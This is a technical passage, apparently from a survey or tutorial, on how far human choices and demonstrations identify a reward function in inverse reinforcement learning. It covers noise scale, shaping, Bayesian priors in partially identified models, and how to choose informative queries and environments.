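Noisy comparisons narrow down the reward function more than error-free ones do, because how often a person errs depends on how strongly they prefer one option. Someone who never errs makes the same choice whether the two options are worth 3 and 1 or 30 and 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a person picks the better option 88% of the time in the first case and practically always in the second. The frequencies therefore seem to identify the scale of the reward.

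But the formula contains only the product β(R(A) − R(B)). Rewards of 30 and 10 with β = 0.1 also give 88%. The theorems of Cao and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour all assume that β, or the temperature 1/β, is known. If β is unknown, these choices determine the reward only up to a positive factor. A posterior calculated with β fixed at 1 will still narrow around a definite scale, but that scale comes from the analyst's choice of β.

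Economists derive the same choice probabilities without assuming that the agent makes mistakes. In the models that Rawat and Rust review, the agent always takes its best action, but it responds to influences on its reward that the observer can't see. The spread of these influences, σ, plays the same role as the temperature. Rawat and Rust leave σ out of the formula when they invert the choice probabilities to recover differences in Q, so they are in effect measuring reward in units of σ.

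Suppose one person takes the bypass 88% of the time and another takes it 73% of the time. If both have β = 1, the difference in reward between the two roads is twice as large for the first person. The data are equally consistent with both people having the same difference in reward and the first person having twice the β. An assistant that serves only one of them can ignore this ambiguity, since doubling a reward leaves its optimal policy unchanged. But when two people who want different routes share a car, an assistant that adds up their inferred rewards will favour the more consistent chooser, who may just be paying more attention.

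### When the ambiguity does harm

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Two reward functions can meet this condition for one use but not for another.

Most of the sources in the table are sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the environment where we collected the data. Error-free comparisons of fragments can be insufficient, because they reveal only the order of the rewards. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3 under one reward function and 0, 2 and 3 under another. Both functions rank the outcomes the same way, but an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes is worth 1.5, which is more than the middle outcome under the first function and less under the second.

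The test gets harder when the environment changes. Suppose the road to the coast is closed, so anyone who sets out from town drives all day and ends up back in town. Under the coast reward, setting out gives a reward of −1 and achieves nothing, and with β = 1 the person does it 27% of the time. Under the trip reward, setting out gives a reward of 1 every day, and the person does it 73% of the time. The two rewards were indistinguishable while the road was open, but their optimal policies are now opposite.

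This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, which holds in every environment, because the shaping term depends on where an action leads. If we recalculated it for the closed road, a journey that starts and ends in town would get no adjustment, and the two rewards would agree again. But the trip reward gives 1 for setting out, and that 1 includes the value of arriving at the coast on the old road. Rawat and Rust make the general point that equivalent rewards defined over states and actions imply different behaviour once the transition probabilities change.

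Attaching rewards to outcomes as well as actions does not avoid the problem. Nobody ever set out and ended up back in town while the road was open, so the old data do not constrain the reward for that outcome. Skalse and colleagues prove a strong general version of this. For any choice of expected rewards for the actions whose consequences have changed, some reward function that is equivalent to the true one in the old environment has exactly those expected rewards in the new one. Without further assumptions, then, even a perfect record of behaviour in one environment may give no information about what to do where another environment differs.

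### Assumptions that restore identification

Economists have dealt with this problem for decades because they often want to predict behaviour under untried policies. The most common remedy in Rawat and Rust's survey is to assume that the reward has a known form with few unknown parameters. Another is to assume that in each state we know the reward of one action, which they call an anchor action. Choice probabilities leave exactly one number per state undetermined. The anchor action's reward supplies that number, and the remaining rewards then follow from the choice probabilities.

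The result depends heavily on the anchor. In the example, an analyst might naturally assume that staying put is worth nothing in either place. Only the trip reward satisfies this assumption and fits the behaviour. If the person's true reward is the coast reward, the analyst will fit the behaviour perfectly and have no remaining ambiguity, but will predict 73% for the closed road when the truth is 27%. If the analyst had instead known that a journey has a reward of −1 in either direction, the same calculation would have returned the coast reward. The behaviour fits both anchors equally well, so it can't help us choose between them.

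It can also be hard to tell from behaviour whether a choice reflects an agent's reward or its beliefs. A person may travel to the coast because they enjoy it, or because they overestimate the chance of good weather there. Economists usually assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs about what will follow their actions match the true probabilities. They also often take the discount factor as known. Researchers can sometimes assume the reward and infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that sets the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then infers what the servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances.

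A known deadline can also help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues study agents whose reward stays the same from day to day but whose task ends at a fixed time. As the end approaches, the future matters less, and the change in behaviour separates immediate rewards from the value of later states. On the last day, the person has no reason to travel except the journey itself, so they set out 27% of the time under the coast reward and 73% under the trip reward. The change in behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant if the actions vary enough in their effects, the agent can reach every state, and we know the reward at the end. For the town and the coast, a two-day task is long enough. Observing the same agent in a sufficiently different environment can have the same effect.

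### Questions that don't need the true reward

Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the data, so the ambiguity does not affect them. Rawat and Rust cite papers by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) that establish this for certain classes of counterfactual. In the example, suppose someone offers the person a bonus of 1 for each day they stay in town. Adding the bonus to both rewards leaves the difference between them unchanged, and since the road is still open, that difference is still shaping that has no effect on behaviour. Both rewards predict that the person will now set out 27% of the time instead of 62%. To make this prediction, the analyst has to know the size of the bonus in units of reward. If the bonus is in money, that means knowing what money is worth to the person on that scale.

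Questions about welfare are harder to answer from behaviour, because the person stays at the coast 99% of the time under both rewards. Under the coast reward, the coast has a value of 4 and the town a value of 1, so the person is better off at the coast. Under the trip reward, the coast has a value of 0 and the town still has a value of 1, so they are better off in town.

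## What a posterior does where the data are silent

A posterior gives a probability to every set of reward functions, even when no behaviour could distinguish the functions in one set from those in another. Among rewards that fit the data equally well, the relative probabilities come entirely from the prior.

### Why the prior survives along a flat direction

In the two-route example, choices between the bypass and the old road identify only the sum of the weights, φ = θ₁ + θ₂. Let δ = θ₁ − θ₂ be the difference, which determines how the person would choose between the motorway and the country lane. Since φ and δ together fix both weights, we can write the prior as

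p(φ, δ) = p(φ) × p(δ | φ)

The second factor is the distribution of the difference among people who share the same sum. The person takes the bypass with probability σ(φ), so the likelihood contains φ but not δ, and Bayes' theorem gives

p(φ, δ | data) ∝ p(data | φ) × p(φ) × p(δ | φ)

The first two factors combine into the posterior for φ, and nothing multiplies the third:

p(φ, δ | data) = p(φ | data) × p(δ | φ)

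So for any given sum, the difference has the same distribution before and after we see the data. Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, trace this observation back at least to Joseph Kadane in 1974. The same result holds for any reward model if φ stands for whatever the data identify and δ for everything else. For the person who moves between town and coast, φ would be the choice probabilities and δ the two potentials.

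Suppose the person takes the bypass 88% of the time, so that the estimate of φ approaches 2. With independent standard normal priors, the weight on speed, θ₁, has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71 given a sum of 2. After a million choices, the posterior for θ₁ is practically this distribution. Moon and Schorfheide's 2012 supplement to the published paper proves the general result that the posterior converges to the prior's conditional distribution at the estimated φ. In effect, the data determine φ, and the prior determines the probabilities of the weights consistent with it.

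Sometimes the data confine a parameter to a region instead of a line. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* finds that, in such cases, the posterior density falls to zero exponentially fast outside the region but stays above a positive constant inside it.

### Why beliefs about an unidentified weight still move

The choices don't identify θ₁, yet 200 of them cut its variance from 1 to about 0.5. This is consistent with the result above, because that result concerns the distribution of θ₁ for a given sum. The marginal distribution averages over possible sums, and the choices have changed how probable each sum is. Under the prior, θ₁ has a correlation of 0.71 with the sum, so learning about the sum also changes beliefs about θ₁. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) describes the general case: data that add no information about a parameter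 once the identified quantities are known can still change its marginal distribution, if the prior makes the parameter and those quantities dependent.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, shows that a proper prior (one whose total probability is 1) always makes a Bayesian analysis of a nonidentified model possible, but that some quantities have exactly the same marginal distribution before and after the data. The difference δ in the route example is such a quantity.

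### A narrow interval from a tight prior

Now suppose a second analyst believes that people hardly care about quiet, and gives θ₂ a prior standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. The prior for θ₁ stays the same, and so do the 200 near-even choices. The inverse covariance becomes

Σ⁻¹ = [1 0; 0 100] + 50 × [1 1; 1 1]

Inverting this matrix gives θ₁ a standard deviation of 0.17. The first analyst's was 0.71.

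| Near-even choices between the same two roads | SD of θ₁ if θ₂ has prior SD 1 | SD of θ₁ if θ₂ has prior SD 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 20,000 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.0995 |

The weight on speed, θ₁, equals the sum minus the weight on quiet, θ₂. Once the choices have fixed the sum, the only uncertainty left about θ₁ is the uncertainty about θ₂, which the second analyst set at about 0.1 before seeing any choices. The 95% interval for θ₁ is therefore about ±0.2, although no choice traded speed against quiet.

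The second analyst learned less by the usual measure, since the log-determinant fell by 3.9 from prior to posterior, compared with 4.6 for the first analyst. Yet the second analyst's interval for θ₁ is a quarter as wide. The difference δ, whose distribution did not change under the first prior, now narrows from a standard deviation of 1.00 to 0.24. The choices still leave one quantity's distribution unchanged, as Poirier's result requires, but that quantity is now θ₁ − 100θ₂, which an analyst is unlikely to plot.

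A third analyst could just as easily have put the tight prior on speed. Suppose again that the person takes the bypass 88% of the time, and that both analysts observe unlimited choices. The second analyst concludes that the weights are about 1.98 for speed and 0.02 for quiet, and the third concludes the reverse, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each weight. If the person then has to choose between the motorway and the lane, the second analyst predicts that they will take the motorway 88% of the time, and the third predicts 12%.

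Both priors imply the same distribution for the sum, so the choices can't be evidence for one analyst's prior over the other's. The two analyses even have the same marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a model and its prior together give to the data. Statisticians often use it to compare models.

### Credible intervals and coverage

When the data identify a parameter, Bayesian credible intervals and frequentist confidence intervals usually agree in large samples. Moon and Schorfheide (2012) show that they differ when the data only restrict the parameter to an identified set, the set of values that fit the data equally well. Credible sets made of the most probable values then leave out parts of the estimated identified set, while confidence sets extend beyond its edges.

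Suppose we know that the person dislikes neither speed nor quiet, so neither weight is negative, and that unlimited choices have shown that the two weights sum to 2. The weight on speed can then be anything from 0 to 2. If the two weights have independent exponential priors with the same mean, the prior given that sum is uniform over this range, so a central 95% credible interval runs from 0.05 to 1.95. Someone who cares only about speed has a weight of 2, which the interval always excludes.

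In the working-paper version, Moon and Schorfheide give an example of the same kind with sampling noise. The identified set has a known length, and its lower end is the mean of the observations. For a length of 1, a noise variance of 1, a sample of 500 and an estimated lower end of 0, their formulas give a 90% credible interval from 0.05 to 0.95 and a 90% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 1.06.

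The confidence interval is wider because it has to contain the parameter 90% of the time wherever the parameter lies in the set. If the parameter is at the lower end, the estimate of that end is too high half the time, so an interval that stopped at the estimated ends would miss the parameter half the time. The credible interval would contain it only 13% of the time, and even less often with more data.

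Bayesians can reasonably reply that lack of identification causes no real difficulty in their approach, a remark Florens and Simoni attribute to Dennis Lindley in 1971. A subjective posterior describes what someone with a particular prior should believe after seeing the data. Its intervals have the right coverage on average over parameter values drawn from the prior, but not necessarily for every possible value. If the second analyst had interviewed thousands of travellers and found that almost none cared about quiet, it would be foolish to ignore the interviews, and an interval of ±0.2 would be reasonable.

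This defends the interval as a statement of belief, but it doesn't show that the data ruled out rival rewards, which is the second step of the argument from narrowing. The interviews ruled them out, and the 200 choices gave information only about the sum. A reader who doubts the interviews can't tell this from the interval alone. Moon and Schorfheide therefore recommend reporting an estimate of the identified set, and information about the prior within it, alongside any credible set.

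### A posterior over sets

Some newer methods put the posterior on the identified set itself. *Bayesian inference in partially identified models* (2016) uses this approach to check, for example, whether the data rule out a positive effect of some variable on utility. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Tamer and Walker, 2026) extends it to choices that depend on continuous variables, without first binning those variables.

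For the routes, the method starts with a prior on p, the probability that the person takes the bypass, and updates it on the choices. Each value of p implies that the two weights sum to ln(p / (1 − p)), and the weight pairs with that sum form a line. The posterior on p therefore gives a posterior over lines. As choices accumulate, the position of the line becomes certain, but the line gets no shorter. Tamer and Walker prove that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates around the true identified set and the prior's influence on it fades.

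Under this method, a person who takes the bypass 88% of the time may well dislike speed, because every line includes negative values of θ₁. The second analyst's ordinary posterior would give that possibility almost zero probability, and the difference is due to the prior.

The method can also expose some false assumptions. Suppose we assume that neither weight is negative, but the person takes the bypass only 30% of the time. The sum is then −0.85, which no pair of non-negative weights can produce, so the identified set is empty. Tamer and Walker show that the posterior probability of an empty set is a consistent test for this kind of error. But the test can only detect assumptions that conflict with the choice probabilities. Setting θ₂ to zero leaves one value of θ₁ for every possible p, so the set is never empty, however much the person cares about quiet.

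A set is also harder to act on, because an assistant that has only the line can't determine whether the motorway or the lane has the higher expected reward. It has to consider the worst case, ask another question or use a prior after all. If it uses a prior, the user can at least see where the prior entered.

### What the KD-BIRL theorem guarantees

Mandyam and colleagues prove a contraction theorem for KD-BIRL that is about as strong a result as a posterior can achieve when some rewards are indistinguishable. Their method replaces the Boltzmann formula with a kernel density estimate of how behaviour depends on reward, which requires training demonstrations from agents whose rewards are already known. The estimate gives a demonstration a higher likelihood under a candidate reward if similar demonstrations came from agents with similar rewards.

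Let n be the number of demonstrations from the new task and m the number from the training tasks. For any ε > 0, the theorem states that the posterior probability of

{R : ‖p(· | R) − p(· | R*)‖ < ε}

goes to 1 as n and m go to infinity. Here R* is the true reward, p(· | R) is the distribution of demonstrations under reward R, and the norm is the total absolute difference between two such distributions. The set therefore contains the rewards that predict nearly the same demonstrations as the true one.

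The proof treats each equivalence class as a single point, which removes the ambiguity. It then applies Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem, under which the posterior concentrates at the truth if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth and tests can distinguish the truth from the alternatives.

The theorem requires the prior to give positive probability to rewards arbitrarily close to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much their predicted demonstrations differ. The space of rewards must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. The true likelihood must be smooth, and the training tasks must cover the reward space well enough for the estimated likelihood to converge to it. The new demonstrator must relate reward to behaviour in the same way as the training demonstrators.

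If the conditions hold, then with enough data the posterior will correctly predict further behaviour of the same kind. As Mandyam and colleagues note, the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so an analyst can't use it to judge whether 500 demonstrations are enough. It also doesn't determine how the posterior distributes its mass within the equivalence class. By the factorisation above, the prior determines that when the likelihood is the true one.

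In a KD-BIRL experiment on a 2 × 2 grid, the true reward is 1 in one square and 0 in the other three, and the posterior concentrates close to these values. Demonstrations can't determine the overall level of the rewards. The prior fixes it here because it confines each reward to the range from 0 to 1, and adding any nonzero constant to the true reward function would push at least one square outside that range.

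On a 5 × 5 grid with one rewarding corner, the posterior mean gives the wrong reward in some squares. Mandyam and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning 25 separate rewards. They still place the mean in the true reward's equivalence class, because an agent following it would head for the rewarding corner. The theorem's condition is stricter, since it requires equivalent rewards to give each demonstration the same probability.

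### Identification by restriction

The assumptions that restore identification work by excluding most of the rewards along a flat direction. In 1950 the economists Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl warned against the temptation to choose a model because it makes the interesting quantities identifiable. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, quotes the warning and describes a practice that respects it: first report what follows from the data under minimal assumptions, then add assumptions and show how each one shrinks the set. For a person whose weights sum to 2, such a report might look like this:

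| Added assumption | Possible weights on speed |
|---|---|
| None beyond the choice model | Any |
| Neither weight is negative | 0 to 2 |
| The weight on quiet is between −0.2 and 0.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| The weight on quiet is zero | 2 |

The last row is the tight-prior example with a standard deviation of zero. Every linear reward model makes this kind of assumption about each feature it leaves out. Suppose the bypass is also always one unit more scenic than the old road, and the person cares only about scenery. A model whose only feature is speed will fit the choices perfectly, and its posterior will narrow around a speed weight of 2. The posterior will show no uncertainty about scenery because the model has no weight for it. Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge that their feature-based version similarly assumes that the features capture all the information in a state and action.

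A sparsity restriction favors rewards with few non-zero weights, or few changes over time, but it doesn't always single out one reward. If the weights on speed and quiet must sum to 2, for example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) each have one non-zero weight, so sparsity alone doesn't determine whether the person cares about speed or quiet.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, study agents whose reward may change at every step, which makes the ambiguity worse. Infinitely many reward sequences produce the same policy. One of their methods selects a sequence with the fewest changes. The other looks for a low-rank sequence, in which the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features. This method has to find both the features and the weights.

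Both methods work well when the restriction is true. The researchers tested the low-rank method on a 5 × 5 grid where the true reward had two features, one for a home square and one for a water square. They then blocked some of the paths and computed the best policy for the recovered reward. Trajectories sampled from the true reward's best policy had an average log-likelihood of −1.2516 under the recovered reward's policy, very close to the −1.2495 they had under the true reward's best policy. Two earlier methods scored −1.3236 and −1.3546.

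To test the fewest-changes method, Shehab and colleagues built rewards that changed exactly five times in 50 steps. Given the exact policy or 8 million trajectories, the method found all five changes. It found an average of 3.5 with a million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. They interpret this as the method fitting a simpler reward when there is more uncertainty, which is a sensible default. But an analyst who didn't know the true number could easily conclude from the 1.1 that the agent's reward changed only about once.

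More data corrects that error because the restriction is true. If the restriction is false, more data may not help. Suppose an agent's real reward changes at every step, but differs from some reward that is fixed over time only by potential shaping that varies over time. The two rewards produce the same policy, so the method will return a fixed reward even if it is given the exact policy.

Florens and Simoni explain why the data can't reveal such a mistake. Choosing one member of each equivalence class makes a model identified, but the model still predicts the same distributions of data. A degenerate prior fixes an unidentified parameter at a single value, and they call identification by such a prior "completely artificial" in models with finitely many parameters. A posterior restricted in this way can narrow to a point even if the restriction is false.

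## Rounds that add information and rounds that repeat it

A restriction on the reward removes a flat direction by assumption. Data of a new kind can remove it by observation. Suppose that only 100 of the 200 choices are between the bypass and the old road. The other 100 are between the motorway and the country lane, where the faster route is also the noisier one, so the feature difference is (1, −1). If both kinds of choice split about evenly, each comparison again contributes a factor of 1/4, and the total curvature is

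Σ⁻¹ = [1 0; 0 1] + 25 × [1 1; 1 1] + 25 × [1 −1; −1 1] = [51 0; 0 51]

Both directions now have a variance of 1/51, and so do both weights. The 95% interval for the weight on speed is ±0.27, compared with ±1.39 after 200 choices between the same two roads. We know the sum of the weights a little less precisely than before, but we have learned their difference, which we could not have learned from any number of the old comparisons.

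Even a few comparisons on a new question can help a lot. After the 200 choices between the bypass and the old road, ten more between the same two roads lower the log-determinant by 0.05 and leave the largest variance at 1. Ten choices between the motorway and the lane, if they also split evenly, instead lower the log-determinant by 1.8 and the largest variance to 1/6. The posterior narrows in both cases. A steep fall after many rounds of slow decline suggests that the earlier rounds may have given no information about a whole direction.

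A new kind of question is less useful if the answer is nearly certain. Someone with weights (2, −2) takes the motorway 98% of the time, and each of their answers adds a factor of only 0.018 instead of 0.25. A motorway toll that lowers their reward by 4 units would make the choice even again. Several of the methods below add a known reward in this way until the person is close to indifferent.

### Environments that an experimenter chooses

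Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea from single questions to whole environments. They consider agents that never err and rewards that depend only on the state. Some rewards lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment because they differ only in their units or by a constant. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational and argue that it is superficial. Other rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environments tried so far but would lead to different behaviour in another. This ambiguity is experimental, and further experiments can remove it.

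In one maze, the agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y is slightly rewarding too, and the agent goes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path. More observations in this maze can't distinguish these possibilities. After the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's behaviour shows that y is rewarding. In another maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives some information about the relative size of the two rewards.

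An experimenter who can build any environment needs few of them. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament, in which the agent can stay in one state or move to another. Then, for every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The state's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the gamble's probability of reaching the best state at the point where the agent switches to it, which a binary search can find. One environment can pose these choices for all states at once, so the number of environments grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the allowed error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

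The guarantee doesn't cover an agent with a reward of zero everywhere, since no experiment can rule out that reward.

Most experimenters can't build arbitrary environments, so Amin and Singh also tested a learner that could only place walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The learner chose each maze greedily, to remove as much volume as possible from the set of reward functions consistent with the behaviour so far. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square was 0.27 on average. The better of two methods that drew mazes at random had an error of 0.97 after 25 mazes, which the greedy learner had reached after 16. With a single maze, even the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried had an error above 5.

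The random methods also seemed to stop improving. Amin and Singh suggest that these methods may have exhausted the information in the mazes they typically drew. If so, mazes that all look different can still amount to repeated data, because a new maze adds information only if the rival rewards predict different behaviour in it.

### Tasks that arrive on their own

An assistant usually can't choose its tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that works for the same person on a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, such as one for parallel parking. The person also has an unknown reward that applies to every task and might include courtesy to other drivers. The right behaviour maximises the sum of the two rewards.

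Two versions of the unknown reward are equivalent here if they give the same optimal policies in every possible task. Amin and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when they differ by a constant. Unlike in the earlier work, scale is not ambiguous, because the known task rewards provide a unit of measurement. For example, if doubling the person's reward would change how they trade courtesy against a known bonus for parking, some task can reveal the difference in scale.

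If the agent can choose the tasks, it can identify the reward easily. In each state, the person can either stay or move to a reference state with a reward of zero. The agent adds a known bonus or penalty for staying, sees what the person chooses, and adjusts the amount for the next task. Each task halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so seven tasks reduce the error from 1 to below 0.01 however many states there are.

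When the tasks arrive on their own, the agent proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of rewards that contains the true one, and acts on the reward at its centre. After a mistake, the demonstration shows which half of the ellipsoid the true reward lies in. The agent discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. With d features, this multiplies the volume by at most exp(−1/(2(d + 1))). No update eliminates a reward within ε/2 of the true one, so the volume can't shrink for ever, and the number of mistakes is at most

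2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

For two features and ε = 0.1, the agent makes at most 48 mistakes, whatever the tasks are. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d log(1/ε), where d is the number of features.

The bound limits mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the reward. If the same task keeps arriving, the agent needs only one demonstration to handle it and learns nothing more. Amin and colleagues prove that the centre is within ε of the true reward once no possible task could cause another mistake, but an agent that can't choose its tasks can't bring this about. A long run without mistakes is therefore weak evidence of identification, since the tasks may simply have been similar.

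The ellipsoid's volume can be misleading. Suppose both route weights lie between −1 and 1, and every task is a choice between the bypass and the old road with a different toll. By the standard formula for the ellipsoid method in two dimensions, each mistake multiplies the ellipsoid's width along the sum of the weights by 2/3 and its width along their difference by 1.15. After five mistakes, its area has fallen by 73%, but it is twice as long as it was at the start in the direction the tasks never test. This stretching comes from fitting an ellipsoid around the set, not from anything the person did.

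Amin and colleagues also consider a fixed environment in which the agent can choose only the task rewards. Each policy has a vector of expected features, and the guarantee depends on how much these vectors vary in the direction where they vary least. If all policies have the same value along some direction, the agent can never learn the reward along it. If the bypass and the old road are the only choices, this variation is zero for the difference between speed and quiet, so no tolls could reveal that difference.

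### A test to run before collecting data

Two environments are often enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the demonstrator makes errors in a known way. With a single environment, an entropy-regularised agent's behaviour leaves one free number per state in the reward, by the earlier theorem. Cao and colleagues prove that data from a second agent with the same reward can remove all of this freedom except a constant, provided that the two agents face sufficiently different transition probabilities or have different discount factors.

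The town and coast example shows why observing a more patient person helps tell rewards apart. Under both the coast reward and the trip reward, a person with a discount factor of 0.5 sets out from town 62% of the time. With a discount factor of γ, setting out is worth 3γ − 1 more than staying under the coast reward, and 1 − γ more under the trip reward. Both gaps are 0.5 when γ is 0.5, but they are 1.7 and 0.1 when γ is 0.9. A more patient person with γ = 0.9 and the same reward would therefore set out 85% of the time under the coast reward and 52% under the trip reward, because that person gives more weight to future days by the sea, which are worth something only under the coast reward.

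Cao and colleagues state their condition in terms of all possible pairs of value functions, which makes it hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. The reward has to be the same when we recover it from either agent, so for every state and action

(1/β) ln π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = (1/β) ln π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)]

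We observe the policies π₁ and π₂ but not the value functions v₁ and v₂, which together contain 2n unknowns if there are n states. The equations for these unknowns are linear, so we can collect their coefficients in a matrix with 2n columns. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent equations, and 2n minus the rank is the number of unknowns that remain free. At least one always remains free, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1.

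The coefficients contain only transition probabilities and discount factors. Nobody has to observe a single action to calculate the rank, so an analyst can use it to decide whose behaviour to record. For the town and the coast, the required rank is 3. If the first person has a discount factor of 0.5 and an open road, the options for the second person compare as follows:

| Second person's situation | Rank | Second-smallest singular value |
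|---|---|---|
| Open road, discount factor 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Open road, discount factor 0.51 | 3 | 0.009 |
| Open road, discount factor 0.9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Road closed in both directions, discount factor 0.5 | 3 | 0.29 |

The first row is a repeat. A second person in exactly the same situation supplies no new equations, so two numbers remain free, as with one person. The second row barely passes the test. The second-smallest singular value measures how close the equations are to being redundant, and small values magnify errors in the estimated policies. At 0.51 the errors grow about 37 times as much as at 0.9, so the same precision requires more than a thousand times as much data. Cao and colleagues make the general point that identification is stable only if this singular value isn't too small compared with the largest one.

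The rank test can also give the wrong answer when the transition probabilities are estimated, because a tiny error can make a redundant equation look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safer test, which requires the second-smallest singular value to exceed a threshold proportional to the estimation error. For the closed road, this test still works if the error in each transition matrix has a spectral norm below 0.29.

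The test assumes that both people have the same reward. We can partly check this from their behaviour. Two people's choices in town and at the coast give four independent probabilities, but a shared reward has only three free numbers besides the constant. Most pairs of people with different rewards will therefore behave in ways that no shared reward can explain, although some will happen to fit one.

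### When more experts stop helping

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many experts we observe. Suppose the state also includes the weather, which changes on its own whatever the person does. If we add 10 to the reward for every sunny day, wherever the person is, every option gains the same amount and no choice changes. Rolland and colleagues prove that a variable of this kind always prevents identification, even if each expert faces different weather. This does no harm to an assistant that plans trips, but the assistant can't learn from the data how much the person would pay for more sun.

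They therefore ask only whether every reward that fits the observed experts gives an optimal policy in a particular new environment. This holds exactly when observing another expert in that environment would remove none of the remaining ambiguity. This condition can also be checked by comparing ranks, without any data.

In experiments on a grid with wind, each new expert faced a different distribution of wind directions. The ambiguity in the reward shrank until the fourth expert and then stopped shrinking, though some remained. More experts of the same kind would have repeated information already obtained. But the reward recovered from four experts already gave an optimal policy under a new wind distribution.

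In a second example, from finance, a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. With 400 states and two levels of volatility, the matrix had a rank of 552, far below the 799 needed. The recovered reward still predicted the firm's behaviour at a third, much higher level of volatility. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, the test showed that the reward was exactly identifiable. This is identification by restriction, and it depends on the three quantities being the right ones.

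### Questions that remove volume

A learner that can choose its questions needs a score for them. Sadigh and colleagues use the volume that an answer is expected to remove from the space of candidate rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer multiplies the density of each reward by the probability that the reward gave to it. The fraction of the total that answer A removes is therefore

removed(A) = 1 − E[P(A | θ)]

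where the expectation is over the current posterior. The learner doesn't know which answer it will get, so it picks the question for which the smaller of the two fractions is as large as possible. The probabilities of the two answers sum to 1, so this score can never exceed 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 whenever the learner thinks both answers are equally likely.

Scoring questions by how much density they remove works well if the person never errs. Each answer then eliminates some rewards and leaves the others untouched, and the best question splits the remaining set in half. With noisy answers, the score also counts density that every reward loses equally. If a question offers two identical routes, each answer has a probability of 1/2 whatever the reward weights are. Every reward loses half its density, and normalisation restores it, so the posterior is unchanged. This is why Bıyık and colleagues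 could prove that such a question gets the best possible score.

They replace volume removal with information gain, the epistemic part of the uncertainty about the next answer, which knowing the reward would remove. After the 200 near-even choices between the bypass and the old road, the two scores compare as follows:

| Question | Volume removed | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical routes | 1/2 | 0 |
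| Bypass or old road, again | 1/2 | 0.002 |
| Motorway 1 unit faster and noisier than the lane | 1/2 | 0.15 |
| Motorway 3 units faster and noisier than the lane | 1/2 | 0.42 |

Volume removal can't distinguish between these questions. Information gain favours the last one, because the learner has no idea which answer the person will give but expects them to have a clear preference. So a question that is easy to answer can also be the most informative.

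### Questions chosen for information about mistakes

Information about the reward doesn't always help in choosing actions. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues describe a score that targets the apprentice's decisions instead. In every state, the learner compares each action with the apprentice's current choice and classifies it as no better, better by a tolerable amount, or better by too much. It then requests the demonstration that should be most informative about these classes.

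They prove that this process ends. As long as no policy meets the standard of having a regret below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one state exists where a demonstration has an expected information gain of at least

δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (8k³n)

for n states and k actions. The learner starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about the classes, at most nk ln 3, so it can't keep gaining this much information for ever. The initial uncertainty divided by the minimum gain is an upper bound on the expected number of queries. The bound is very loose. For 100 states and four actions, with β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it comes to about 150 billion queries. On the 10 × 10 grid described earlier, with the same β, ε and δ, the learner met the standard within about 50.

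The proof measures regret under the current posterior, so it guarantees that the learner will become confident in a policy, but that policy may be bad if the prior or the demonstrator model is wrong.

Older scores for choosing queries can fail even when the model is right. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues give an example for a score that Lopes and colleagues proposed in 2009, which selects the state where the expert's action probabilities are most uncertain. In one state, the first action is worth 5 or 7 and the second is worth 1, so the first is always better. In the other state, each action is worth 2 or 3, so either could be better. The first state scores 1.0 and the second 0.86, so the learner queries the first, even though the better action there is already known.

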